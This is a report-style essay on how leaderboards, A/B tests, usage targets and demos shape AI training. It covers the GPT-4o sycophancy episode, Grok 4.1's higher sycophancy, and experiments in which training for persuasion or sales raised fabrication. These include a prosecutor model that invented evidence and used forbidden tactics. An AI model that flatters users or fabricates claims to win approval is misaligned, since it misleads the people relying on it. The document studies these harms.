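Arena's paid service creates a conflict even if Arena treats every customer alike. In its January 2026 announcement, LMArena said that laboratories need "actionable feedback on how to improve their models". Feedback from voters can help a company fix real faults, but it also shows what wins votes. A developer that can't afford the service has less of this information, even if the ranking is impartial.

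Arena responds that it applies the same method to everyone. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to give no preferential treatment, offer flexible prices to non-profits and developers of open models, and keep publishing important datasets. It also promised to keep the leaderboard free and to evaluate all publicly released models fairly "regardless of any commercial interest". IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes the October funding announcement, where Arena presents itself as the neutral third party the world needs. The announcement also introduced an Alignment Index, which measures misconduct by AI agents.

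Arena has a commercial reason to keep these promises, because a ranking that people thought was for sale would soon lose its value. There is no good evidence that paying customers get higher scores. The data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* can't show whether they do, because the data end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began. But the promises don't include publishing a list of customers or a count of each company's private tests, and this information would make it easier for outsiders to check that Arena is keeping its promises.

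### Does a higher rank bring publicity, funding or sales?

Rank brings publicity. Meta put the experimental Maverick's score in its launch announcement, and in 2025 Alibaba Cloud published an article announcing that its Qwen2.5-Max model had earned top rankings on Chatbot Arena. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena as influencing funding, product launches and publicity campaigns.

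The evidence that rank affects sales is weaker. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) states that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, citing work by Chang and colleagues. But better models should both rank higher and sell more, so we would expect this correlation even if no customer had ever looked at a leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues write that rankings affect users' choices, funding and developers' revenue, but did not measure any of these effects.

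Companies' behaviour suggests they think votes matter. Meta tested 27 versions before one release, and Arena's customers were paying it at a rate of $100 million a year. Some of that money surely goes towards making products better, and some comes from businesses that only want to choose a model, so the total doesn't measure what first place is worth.

Researchers could estimate the value of a rank by comparing models with almost the same score, since luck largely decides which of them appears first. If the model in first place regularly gained more users than the one just below it, the rank would be the likely cause.

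## How do sales, usage targets and demos shape what labs optimise?

A company that runs its own chatbot can see directly whether people use it and pay for it, while the effect of a leaderboard rank on sales is hard to estimate. OpenAI, for example, sells monthly subscriptions to ChatGPT. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for 10 months and pays $200. If an update cuts the monthly cancellation rate to 8%, the average subscriber stays for 12.5 months and pays $250. A company that sells advertising has a similar reason to want return visits, because people see more advertisements when they come back more often.

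Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. The decision was controversial because, until then, the priority had been research demonstrations that impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

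To find out whether a new version of a model brings people back, a company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random group of users and comparing them with users who still have the old one. OpenAI's tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

With enough users, such a test can detect small changes. If 40% of people normally return the next day and each group has 100,000 people, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so a rise to 41% would be easy to detect. But the test measures only what the company counts, so if the new version also convinced 100 people of something false and they enjoyed the conversation, the test would record them as satisfied users.

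Users' reactions can then become training data. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o, its default model from May 2024. According to people who worked on them, early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put an anonymous version on Arena, it did far better than expected.

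Approval rose while measured ability stayed about the same, which is roughly what one would expect if training mainly made answers more appealing. But the employees gave no figures, and science tests don't measure whether answers to everyday questions are clearer or more useful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on the 28th. The company says it trains models on a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

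A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs count for 20% of the total reward, the honest reply still wins by 0.72 to 0.58. Now add a second new signal that favours flattery just as much, also with a weight of 20%. The flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64. A developer who tested either signal alone would have seen no reversal. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's post does not give its real weights.)

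Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and thought it felt off. OpenAI writes that some testers found the behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because users in the A/B test liked it, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

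Complaints began almost at once. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started the full rollback on Monday.

The version may have done well in the A/B test but badly in public because people in the test saw only their own conversations, where praise may seem deserved. After the release, users could compare examples and notice that ChatGPT was calling other people geniuses too. The most vocal users may also have had different tastes from everyone else.

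The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI returned to a version from March, which staff called GG and which was one of the last couple of updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described as too sycophantic. But GG was also better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. A company has to release a whole model, so real improvements can come with unwanted behaviour.

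OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible but has not been publicly tested. Its post doesn't report results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have separated that signal's effect from the others. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help where users tire of flattery or see the results of bad advice. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and someone can stay satisfied for months with an answer they never find out was wrong.

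OpenAI's new release rules addressed the problem more directly. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact) and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good.

### Why customers reward agreement

HH differed from its predecessor in several ways, so its A/B test can't show that flattery brought people back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of agreement in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

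In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone in a Reddit dispute whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had two versions, both using GPT-4o. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report instructing one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

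The table gives the results of the live conversations. Trust ran from 0 to 7 and the other scales from 1 to 7.

| Participant's rating | Effect of the agreeing chatbot, in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.45 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |
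| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |

The agreeing chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those whose chatbot had criticised them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had agreed with them.

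These results give a company a reason to train for agreement, but they probably overstate how much users prefer it to honest advice, because the alternative was a chatbot told to condemn them. Some of the 13% may come from people avoiding a scolding, and a tactful chatbot that pointed out one mistake might have done just as well. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did, though the A/B test of HH suggests actual visits can move in the same direction.

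The researchers also did not know who was at fault in the real conflicts. They set the chatbot's stance before the participant typed anything, so the agreeing version must sometimes have been right. The experiment therefore measures the reward for agreeing with users, whether or not they are mistaken.

Participants did not seem to think they were choosing flattery, and often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair". If a company asked its customers whether they wanted honest advice, they would probably say yes, but they might still rate the flattering version higher.

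How highly people rate a reply is also an imperfect guide to how much it influences them. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some readers that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Readers who were told it came from an AI trusted its source less and rated the reply lower, but it changed their judgement just as much.

### Usage targets and the "code red"

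OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and it was less agreeable. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

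A company can meet such a target without attracting anyone new, because

daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week / 7.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If they used it on three days a week on average, it had about 343 million users a day. Raising the average to 3.15 days, or about one extra day per person every seven weeks, would increase daily users by 5%, to 360 million.

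An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return when ChatGPT is useful to them. This is surely true of many visits, but in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but the study still shows that a company can't treat more visits as proof of more benefit.

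Making a model smarter may also be a less reliable way to meet a usage target than it used to be. *How OpenAI’s Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati, cites an employee who said that every big upgrade in earlier years made ChatGPT's usage surge. It also reports that some staff later noticed a worrying change in how people reacted to improvements. If better answers to hard questions no longer bring people in, a product team has more reason to work on speed, convenience and personality.

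Altman declared a "code red" in early December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had passed OpenAI's models on Arena in November. Schechner and colleagues report that he told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave the top of Arena as an example of where the company should be. He also called for more personalisation, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations and sometimes mirror a person's tone. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* also lists aims unrelated to flattery, including speed, reliability and the ability to handle a wider range of questions.

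The memo is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure reaching training, because it shows a chief executive who was worried about a competitor specifying which signal to use and which leaderboard to win. It doesn't show that later models became more sycophantic. OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful. But executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2, before its release.

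Missing a growth target can be expensive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 and was struggling with subscriber cancellations. OpenAI dismissed the report as "prime clickbait", according to The Next Web. Even so, shares in Oracle, which had a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, fell 7.7%.

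Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI delayed advertising and other projects during the code red. When the company announced in January 2026 that it would begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised that they would not influence the chatbot's answers and that it would not optimise for time spent in the product. The first promise rules out selling recommendations to advertisers, but OpenAI still has an incentive to please users so that they come back and see more advertisements. The second promise covers only time spent, so a company could keep it while still setting targets for daily visitors.

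### Grok 4.1

Few companies publish preference scores and sycophancy scores for the same model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now operates as SpaceXAI, did so for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Its launch post, *Grok 4.1* (2025), reports that users preferred the model to its predecessor in 64.78% of blind comparisons over two weeks, which is equivalent to a lead of about 106 points on Arena's scale. The two settings of Grok 4.1 also took first and second place on Arena, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd, though VentureBeat notes that Grok 4.1 held the top place only briefly.

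On the same day, the company published less flattering results in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, no reasoning | Grok 4.1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rank at launch | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| Sycophancy rate | 7% | 23% | 19% |
| Dishonesty rate | 43% | 46% | 49% |

The sycophancy test counts how often a model agrees with a user who suggests a wrong answer, for example that nitrogen is the missing element in sodium bicarbonate. The dishonesty test, MASK, uses 1,000 questions to count how often a model under pressure to lie contradicts what it says when asked separately.

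Sycophancy rose roughly threefold, but the rise in dishonesty is less certain. If each score covers all 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2 percentage points, so the 3-point rise without reasoning could be chance, though the 6-point rise with reasoning probably isn't.

xAI trained Grok for style and personality, using other AI models as reward models, and this may have made it more sycophantic. But the company didn't publish scores for an otherwise identical model without that training, so other changes could have caused the rise in sycophancy. Agreeing with false suggestions may also have won Grok few votes, since most people who compare two chatbots aren't proposing wrong answers about chemistry. That agreement could be a side effect of training for a warm personality without being the reason people liked the model.

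xAI says that training against sycophancy reduced it in Grok 4.1. The published rate is still well above Grok 4's, so the reduction must be relative to some other version. In that case Grok 4.1 would have been even more sycophantic without the extra training.

xAI did report that Grok 4.1 made fewer factual errors than an earlier fast model when both could search the web. But a model can become more accurate on neutral questions while becoming easier to mislead with a wrong suggestion. In the company's one test of persuasion, the model had to trick a smaller AI model into saying a codeword. Grok 4.1 never succeeded, while Grok 4 had won 13% of the games. This is weak evidence either way, because tricking an AI into saying a word is very different from convincing a person of a wrong answer.

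A later model, Grok 4.20, shows that a developer can reverse such a rise. During its training, xAI used an LLM judge to spot undesirable behaviour and lowered the reward for it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a sycophancy rate of 3–4%, below Grok 4's. In xAI's tests of how often its models went along with a user's persistent delusions, the rate was 4% for Grok 4, 8% for Grok 4.1 and 2% for Grok 4.20, which supports the earlier evidence that Grok 4.1 was unusually agreeable.

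Another test in the same card showed no improvement. xAI took questions from real conversations and wrote versions from two users with opposite beliefs, for example that aliens are or aren't real. Grok 4 gave the two users substantially different answers in 36% of cases, and Grok 4.20 did so in 35% or 38%, depending on the setting. Some of those differences may be reasonable, since a good answer responds to what the user has said. The training may also have taught the model to resist obvious factual mistakes but not the subtler influence of a user's opinion.

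### What a demo selects for

In a demonstration, the company chooses the task, the audience watches for a few minutes, and nobody relies on the result. This favours abilities that people can appreciate immediately, such as a warm voice or a fluent explanation, over those that take time to check, such as calculating tax correctly.

The company can also choose which attempt to show. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The audience sees the successful attempt, but the model fails 70% of the time for customers who try the same task.

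Google went further in December 2023 with a video of its first Gemini model. Google had given the model still images and written prompts and had shortened its replies, but in the video it seemed to watch a person's hands and reply aloud in real time. Google showed in a separate post that the prompt for one scene had pictures of all three rock, paper, scissors gestures together and a hint that it was a game. In the video, the model appeared to recognise the game from hand movements. The video contained real output from the model, but it made the task look much harder than it was.

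The launch post for Grok 4.1 is a more recent and milder case. To show the model's emotional intelligence, xAI printed its reply to someone who missed their cat. The reply is longer than the previous Grok's, mentions the "random meows you still expect to hear", and ends with a heart. A reader can tell within seconds whether it seems kind. The post's other examples are a humorous social media message and a list of sights in San Francisco. The user makes no mistake in any of the examples, so a reader could not notice the model's greater tendency to agree with errors, which xAI reported in the model card.

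There is less evidence that demos shape training than there is for usage. Before 2023, OpenAI's researchers judged projects partly by whether their demos impressed people, but nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without a demo in mind. A demo also matters less when the public can use the model the same day, as with Grok 4.1, because users can try questions that the company did not choose.

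### Customers who can check

A business that buys AI for a particular job can often test models on work for which it already has the answers. An accounting firm could give two models 500 invoices that its staff have already processed and count each model's mistakes. A confident tone wouldn't improve either model's score. On its page *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, Microsoft tells customers who want to build products on the model to run their own evaluations before deploying it.

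Selling to such customers gives labs a reason to improve results that buyers can verify. Some of the sales that OpenAI reportedly missed in 2026 went to Anthropic, which had gained ground in coding and among businesses. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk's company pitched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 more as a tool for coding and other work than as a consumer chatbot, and advertised its benchmark scores, speed and price. Programmers find out fairly soon whether code runs, so persuasive errors should be less profitable in coding than in advice about a quarrel.

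Business buyers don't always check, however. A manager may run a trial by asking employees whether they liked the assistant, which produces another approval score. Checks can also be too easy. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on the two simplest tests for each program produced code whose faults were harder for people to find. A firm that buys AI for work its own staff can't judge, such as advice on foreign law, can check that work little better than a consumer could.

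### Decisions that went against sales

OpenAI has sometimes made choices that risked losing users. It withdrew HH although it had done best with users in the A/B test, and made GPT-5 less agreeable at the risk of annoying people who loved GPT-4o. In October 2025 it also updated GPT-5 to follow its mental health guidelines more closely, and reported that the rate of replies falling short of them had dropped by 65%.

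Harm to users can also cost a company money. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and families accused the company of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o. OpenAI and others argue that it is unclear how far chatbots cause the crises behind such lawsuits. Whatever the courts decide, lawsuits and bad publicity give companies a financial reason to look for harms that usage figures miss. That incentive is strongest for dramatic harms that someone can trace to a conversation. A user who comes away with a wrong belief about a pension or a historical event is unlikely to discover the error, let alone sue.

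In a 2026 interview with TIME, Altman said safety was more important than momentum, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*. He also admitted missteps in product direction and said OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pre-training. Those are product weaknesses, so slowing down to fix them could help sales as well as safety.

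## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained to persuade or to sell?

Votes and usage figures reward persuasion only indirectly, mixed in with everything else people like about an answer. In three recent experiments, researchers made persuasion or sales the main target and then counted false or unsupported statements. One used real people as the audience. The other two used language models, which are less realistic but cheap enough to supply the many thousands of reactions that training needs.

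### Political arguments with real people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of 707 political positions on subjects such as housing, taxation and immigration. They then chatted for two to ten turns with a model instructed to win them over to one side, and rated the position again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. In one of the studies, about 40% of GPT-4o's influence remained a month later.

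Many of the claims used to support a political position can be checked, even if the position itself can't be marked right or wrong. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 such claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the messages, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84.

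To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved. The reward model learned to predict that movement from the conversation so far. In later conversations, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies at each turn (20 in the last study), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This method leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, whereas RLHF would train it to write high-scoring replies.

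The researchers also trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table compares both methods with a change OpenAI made to GPT-4o independently of the study.

| Change | Persuasion, in points on the opinion scale | Share of claims that were accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies of two Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
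| The same Llama models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Without the reward model, the Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points, so the gain of 2.32 points made them about a third more persuasive. That gain can't be compared directly with the loss of 2.22, which is a drop in the share of true claims.

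Imitation made the models more accurate but had no clear effect on persuasion. Many of the conversations they copied came from GPT-4o, which may have been more accurate. Imitation did increase persuasion in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment with short texts, so neither method seems reliably better.

The GPT-4o comparison is the most interesting because OpenAI was not trying to win political arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training. The later version may be GG, the March model that OpenAI restored after withdrawing its most flattering update.

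The size of the drop in accuracy is less certain than its direction. All 198 messages in the fact-checkers' sample came from the August version, so nobody checked whether the automated ratings are equally reliable for the March one. The ratings can also vary between studies. When the researchers told GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, to argue with facts, 56% of its claims were rated accurate in one study and 72% in the next. That variation can't explain the difference between the two GPT-4o versions, because the researchers tested both in the same study and randomly assigned participants to them.

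### More claims and more errors

Models persuaded people best by giving them a lot of information. Each model was given one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or present facts and evidence. Models told to present facts moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

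The instruction to present facts also produced more false claims. With this instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A likely reason is that a model has learned only a few good facts about a topic such as rail fares, so to make 25 claims it has to use facts it reproduces less reliably.

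Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, given the chatbot, instructions and training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They averaged 22.5 claims each, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, against averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Each of these conversations therefore contained about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, while an average conversation contained about 5 and 1.

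Two results suggest that the inaccurate claims were a by-product of packing in more information, rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be chance. In the rest of the data, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

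The fabrication test is weak, though, because the model barely followed the instruction to fabricate. The share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, which is half an extra false claim in a conversation with 20 claims. The experiment can't show what would happen if a model invented evidence freely.

The number of claims also leaves much of the reward model's success unexplained. Picking replies with the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rest may have come from better arguments or a better tone, which the researchers did not measure separately.

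If errors are a by-product, a developer should be able to remove many of them without making the model much less persuasive. The last study's results for GPT-4.5 offer some support for this. The model moved opinions by 10.5 points, nearly as much as the March version of GPT-4o (11.8), and its claims were more accurate both with the instruction to present facts (72% against 62%) and without it (82% against 78%).

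### Selling to simulated customers

A sale is a simpler target than a change of opinion, because a customer either buys or doesn't. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to win over customers, voters and readers. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

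Each model wrote two versions of every text. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each chose the version they preferred. In one training method, the model learned to write texts like the version that most of the audience chose. In the other, which El and Zou call text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both versions.

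According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods.

| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model's pitches | Pitches with misrepresentation, before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
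| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% |

The "6.3% increase in sales" is the amount by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50%. The total number of purchases couldn't rise, because each character had to buy one of the two products. If every seller trained its model this way, none would gain an advantage, but customers would still see the extra misrepresentation. El and Zou describe this as a race to the bottom.

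The 14.0% increase is also small in absolute terms, at about 3 extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each model's pitches for misrepresentation three times, and El and Zou averaged the results. In one round it flagged 18 of the untrained model's pitches and 28 of the trained model's. In each of the other two rounds, it flagged 26 of each model's pitches.

The headline election figures come from two models. Llama's vote share rose by 4.9 percentage points, but the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language came from Qwen. For social media, all the figures come from Qwen with text feedback, and the evidence is much stronger than for elections. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, and the three rounds of grading gave almost the same result.

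The grader counted a text as "disinformation" only if it contained a number or other quantitative claim that was missing from the source. One trained model's report of 80 deaths in a bombing counted because the article said at least 78. An invented quotation would not have counted. The test for misrepresentation in sales pitches was broader. For example, it covered a trained model's claim that a watch case was silicone, when the product description never mentioned the material.

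Training did not always increase errors. When Llama was trained to write popular social media posts, the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback and to 6.64% with the other method. Its posts were still more popular than the untrained model's slightly more than half the time.

El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, whose members they described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts fell slightly. Most of the individual increases in misrepresentation were tiny, but the overall rise is more convincing because it appeared with both models, both methods and both audiences.

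It is less clear that competition for customers caused the rise in misrepresentation. With the first audience, Qwen won almost no extra sales, yet its misrepresentation rose more than Llama's. Perhaps any further training on a model's own pitches makes it less faithful to the product description. El and Zou could have tested this by training another model on random pitches, but they compared the untrained models only with those that had learned from the audience.

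They did check the sales result with real people. Thirty-eight paid participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the ones from Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. That is very close to the win rate with simulated customers. (The result is somewhat less certain than the paper's statistical test implies, because the test treats the 925 choices as independent, although each participant made about 25 of them.)

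The participants saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't tell whether a watch case was really silicone. Their choices show that people like the trained model's pitches, but not that the false details are the reason. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. For example, a customer whose silicone case turns out to be plastic can return it and leave a bad review.

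### Courtroom arguments with fixed evidence

Checking whether a model invented a fact in an open conversation takes a web search. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) made this easier by giving the model a fixed list of evidence. The study used 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor and had three rounds to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant was guilty. Any specific fact missing from both the list and the description of the charge counted as a fabrication.

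The juror reported a probability of guilt after each round. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability over the three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The reward did not depend on whether the defendant was actually guilty, and it had no term for honesty.

Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor on 1,121 of the trials and tested it on the other 100. With a sceptical juror, who started with a 10% probability of guilt, the 4-billion-parameter model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The 8-billion-parameter model's average increase rose from 37 to 86 points, and it also fabricated far more after training.

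One trial concerned a sailor's stolen bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video", neither of which was in the evidence. The trial took place before 1913, when surveillance video did not exist, so a human juror would probably have noticed that the video was made up.

The simulated juror had less reason to object, because its instructions said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". The sceptical juror was also told to demand overwhelming and specific proof. Together, these instructions gave the model a strong incentive to fabricate evidence. The trained model did so in nearly every trial against the sceptical juror, compared with 73% of trials against a neutral one.

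This may also explain why fabrication seemed to help here and not in the political conversations. A model arguing about immigration can draw on everything it learned in training, so it has plenty of true facts to use before it needs false ones. The prosecutor had only the listed evidence, which was sometimes weak, and inventing more was the easiest way to strengthen the case.

### Which tactics worked?

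Wei and colleagues also examined which of 42 tactics were associated with the largest changes in the juror's belief. They classed 31 as acceptable, such as citing an expert, and 11 as misaligned, such as threats, false information, or telling the juror what to believe. A language model recorded which tactics appeared in each of 8,800 arguments. The researchers then removed the average effect of each case, sender model and set of instructions, so that a tactic would not look effective just because it was common in easy cases.

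The tactics most strongly linked to success included giving false information, misrepresenting real evidence, and pressing the juror to adopt a belief. Several honest tactics were also linked to success, including logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for the listener's judgement). These are correlations, and the prosecutor may have chosen different tactics at different moments. Still, they suggest that the model could have improved by reasoning more clearly, though the reward did not favour that over lying.

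The model may have failed to recognise some of its fabrications as false. Wei and colleagues collected 100 invented claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was a true fact about the case. Models from later in training mistook more of the same claims for real evidence. All the models made more mistakes when asked mid-argument than when asked separately. Training had apparently made the model worse at recognising fabricated evidence, as well as more likely to fabricate it.

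### Can training restore the balance?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which tactics are forbidden. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor a list of the 31 permitted and 11 forbidden tactics. Before any persuasion training, this cut misaligned tactics by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Adding a short round of training on 614 arguments with no forbidden tactics helped more. When those arguments came from GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model, the smaller model used 45% fewer misaligned tactics.

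These gains mostly disappeared once the prosecutor started training for belief change. In some cases the model correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway. Models that started from GPT-5.4 mini's examples still remained somewhat more honest than the others.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every type of misaligned tactic that the automated auditor found in an argument. The table compares the results with those from training for belief change alone.

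| Training | Change in misaligned tactics, smaller / larger model | Change in persuasion, smaller / larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change alone | up by more than 25% for both | +76% / +132% |
| Guidance and penalty | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| Guidance, penalty and GPT-5.4 mini's examples | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

The rows start from slightly different models and instructions, so the comparison is rough. It shows that a model can become more persuasive and more honest at the same time, but it gives up more than half of the persuasiveness it could have gained by cheating. The clean examples reduced that loss, probably because they contained effective honest arguments the model might not have found itself. The best combination did about as well as GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 on the same trials.

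The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as announcing that the juror should now be 90% sure, more than it reduced distortions of the facts. This may be partly because of how the penalty worked. Suppose an honest argument would raise the juror's belief by 0.50, and invented evidence would bring that to 0.85. Fabrication adds 0.35, so it still increases the reward after a penalty of 0.30, whereas a coercive phrase that adds only 0.10 doesn't. The auditor also recorded only whether a tactic appeared, so a prosecutor who had invented one witness could invent five more without losing more reward. A penalty for each false claim would remove that loophole.

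Wei and colleagues trained the model to tell real evidence from invented evidence alongside the persuasion training. It became nearly perfect at this but still used almost as many misaligned tactics as before. Conversely, penalties made the model more honest without making it much better at spotting false claims.

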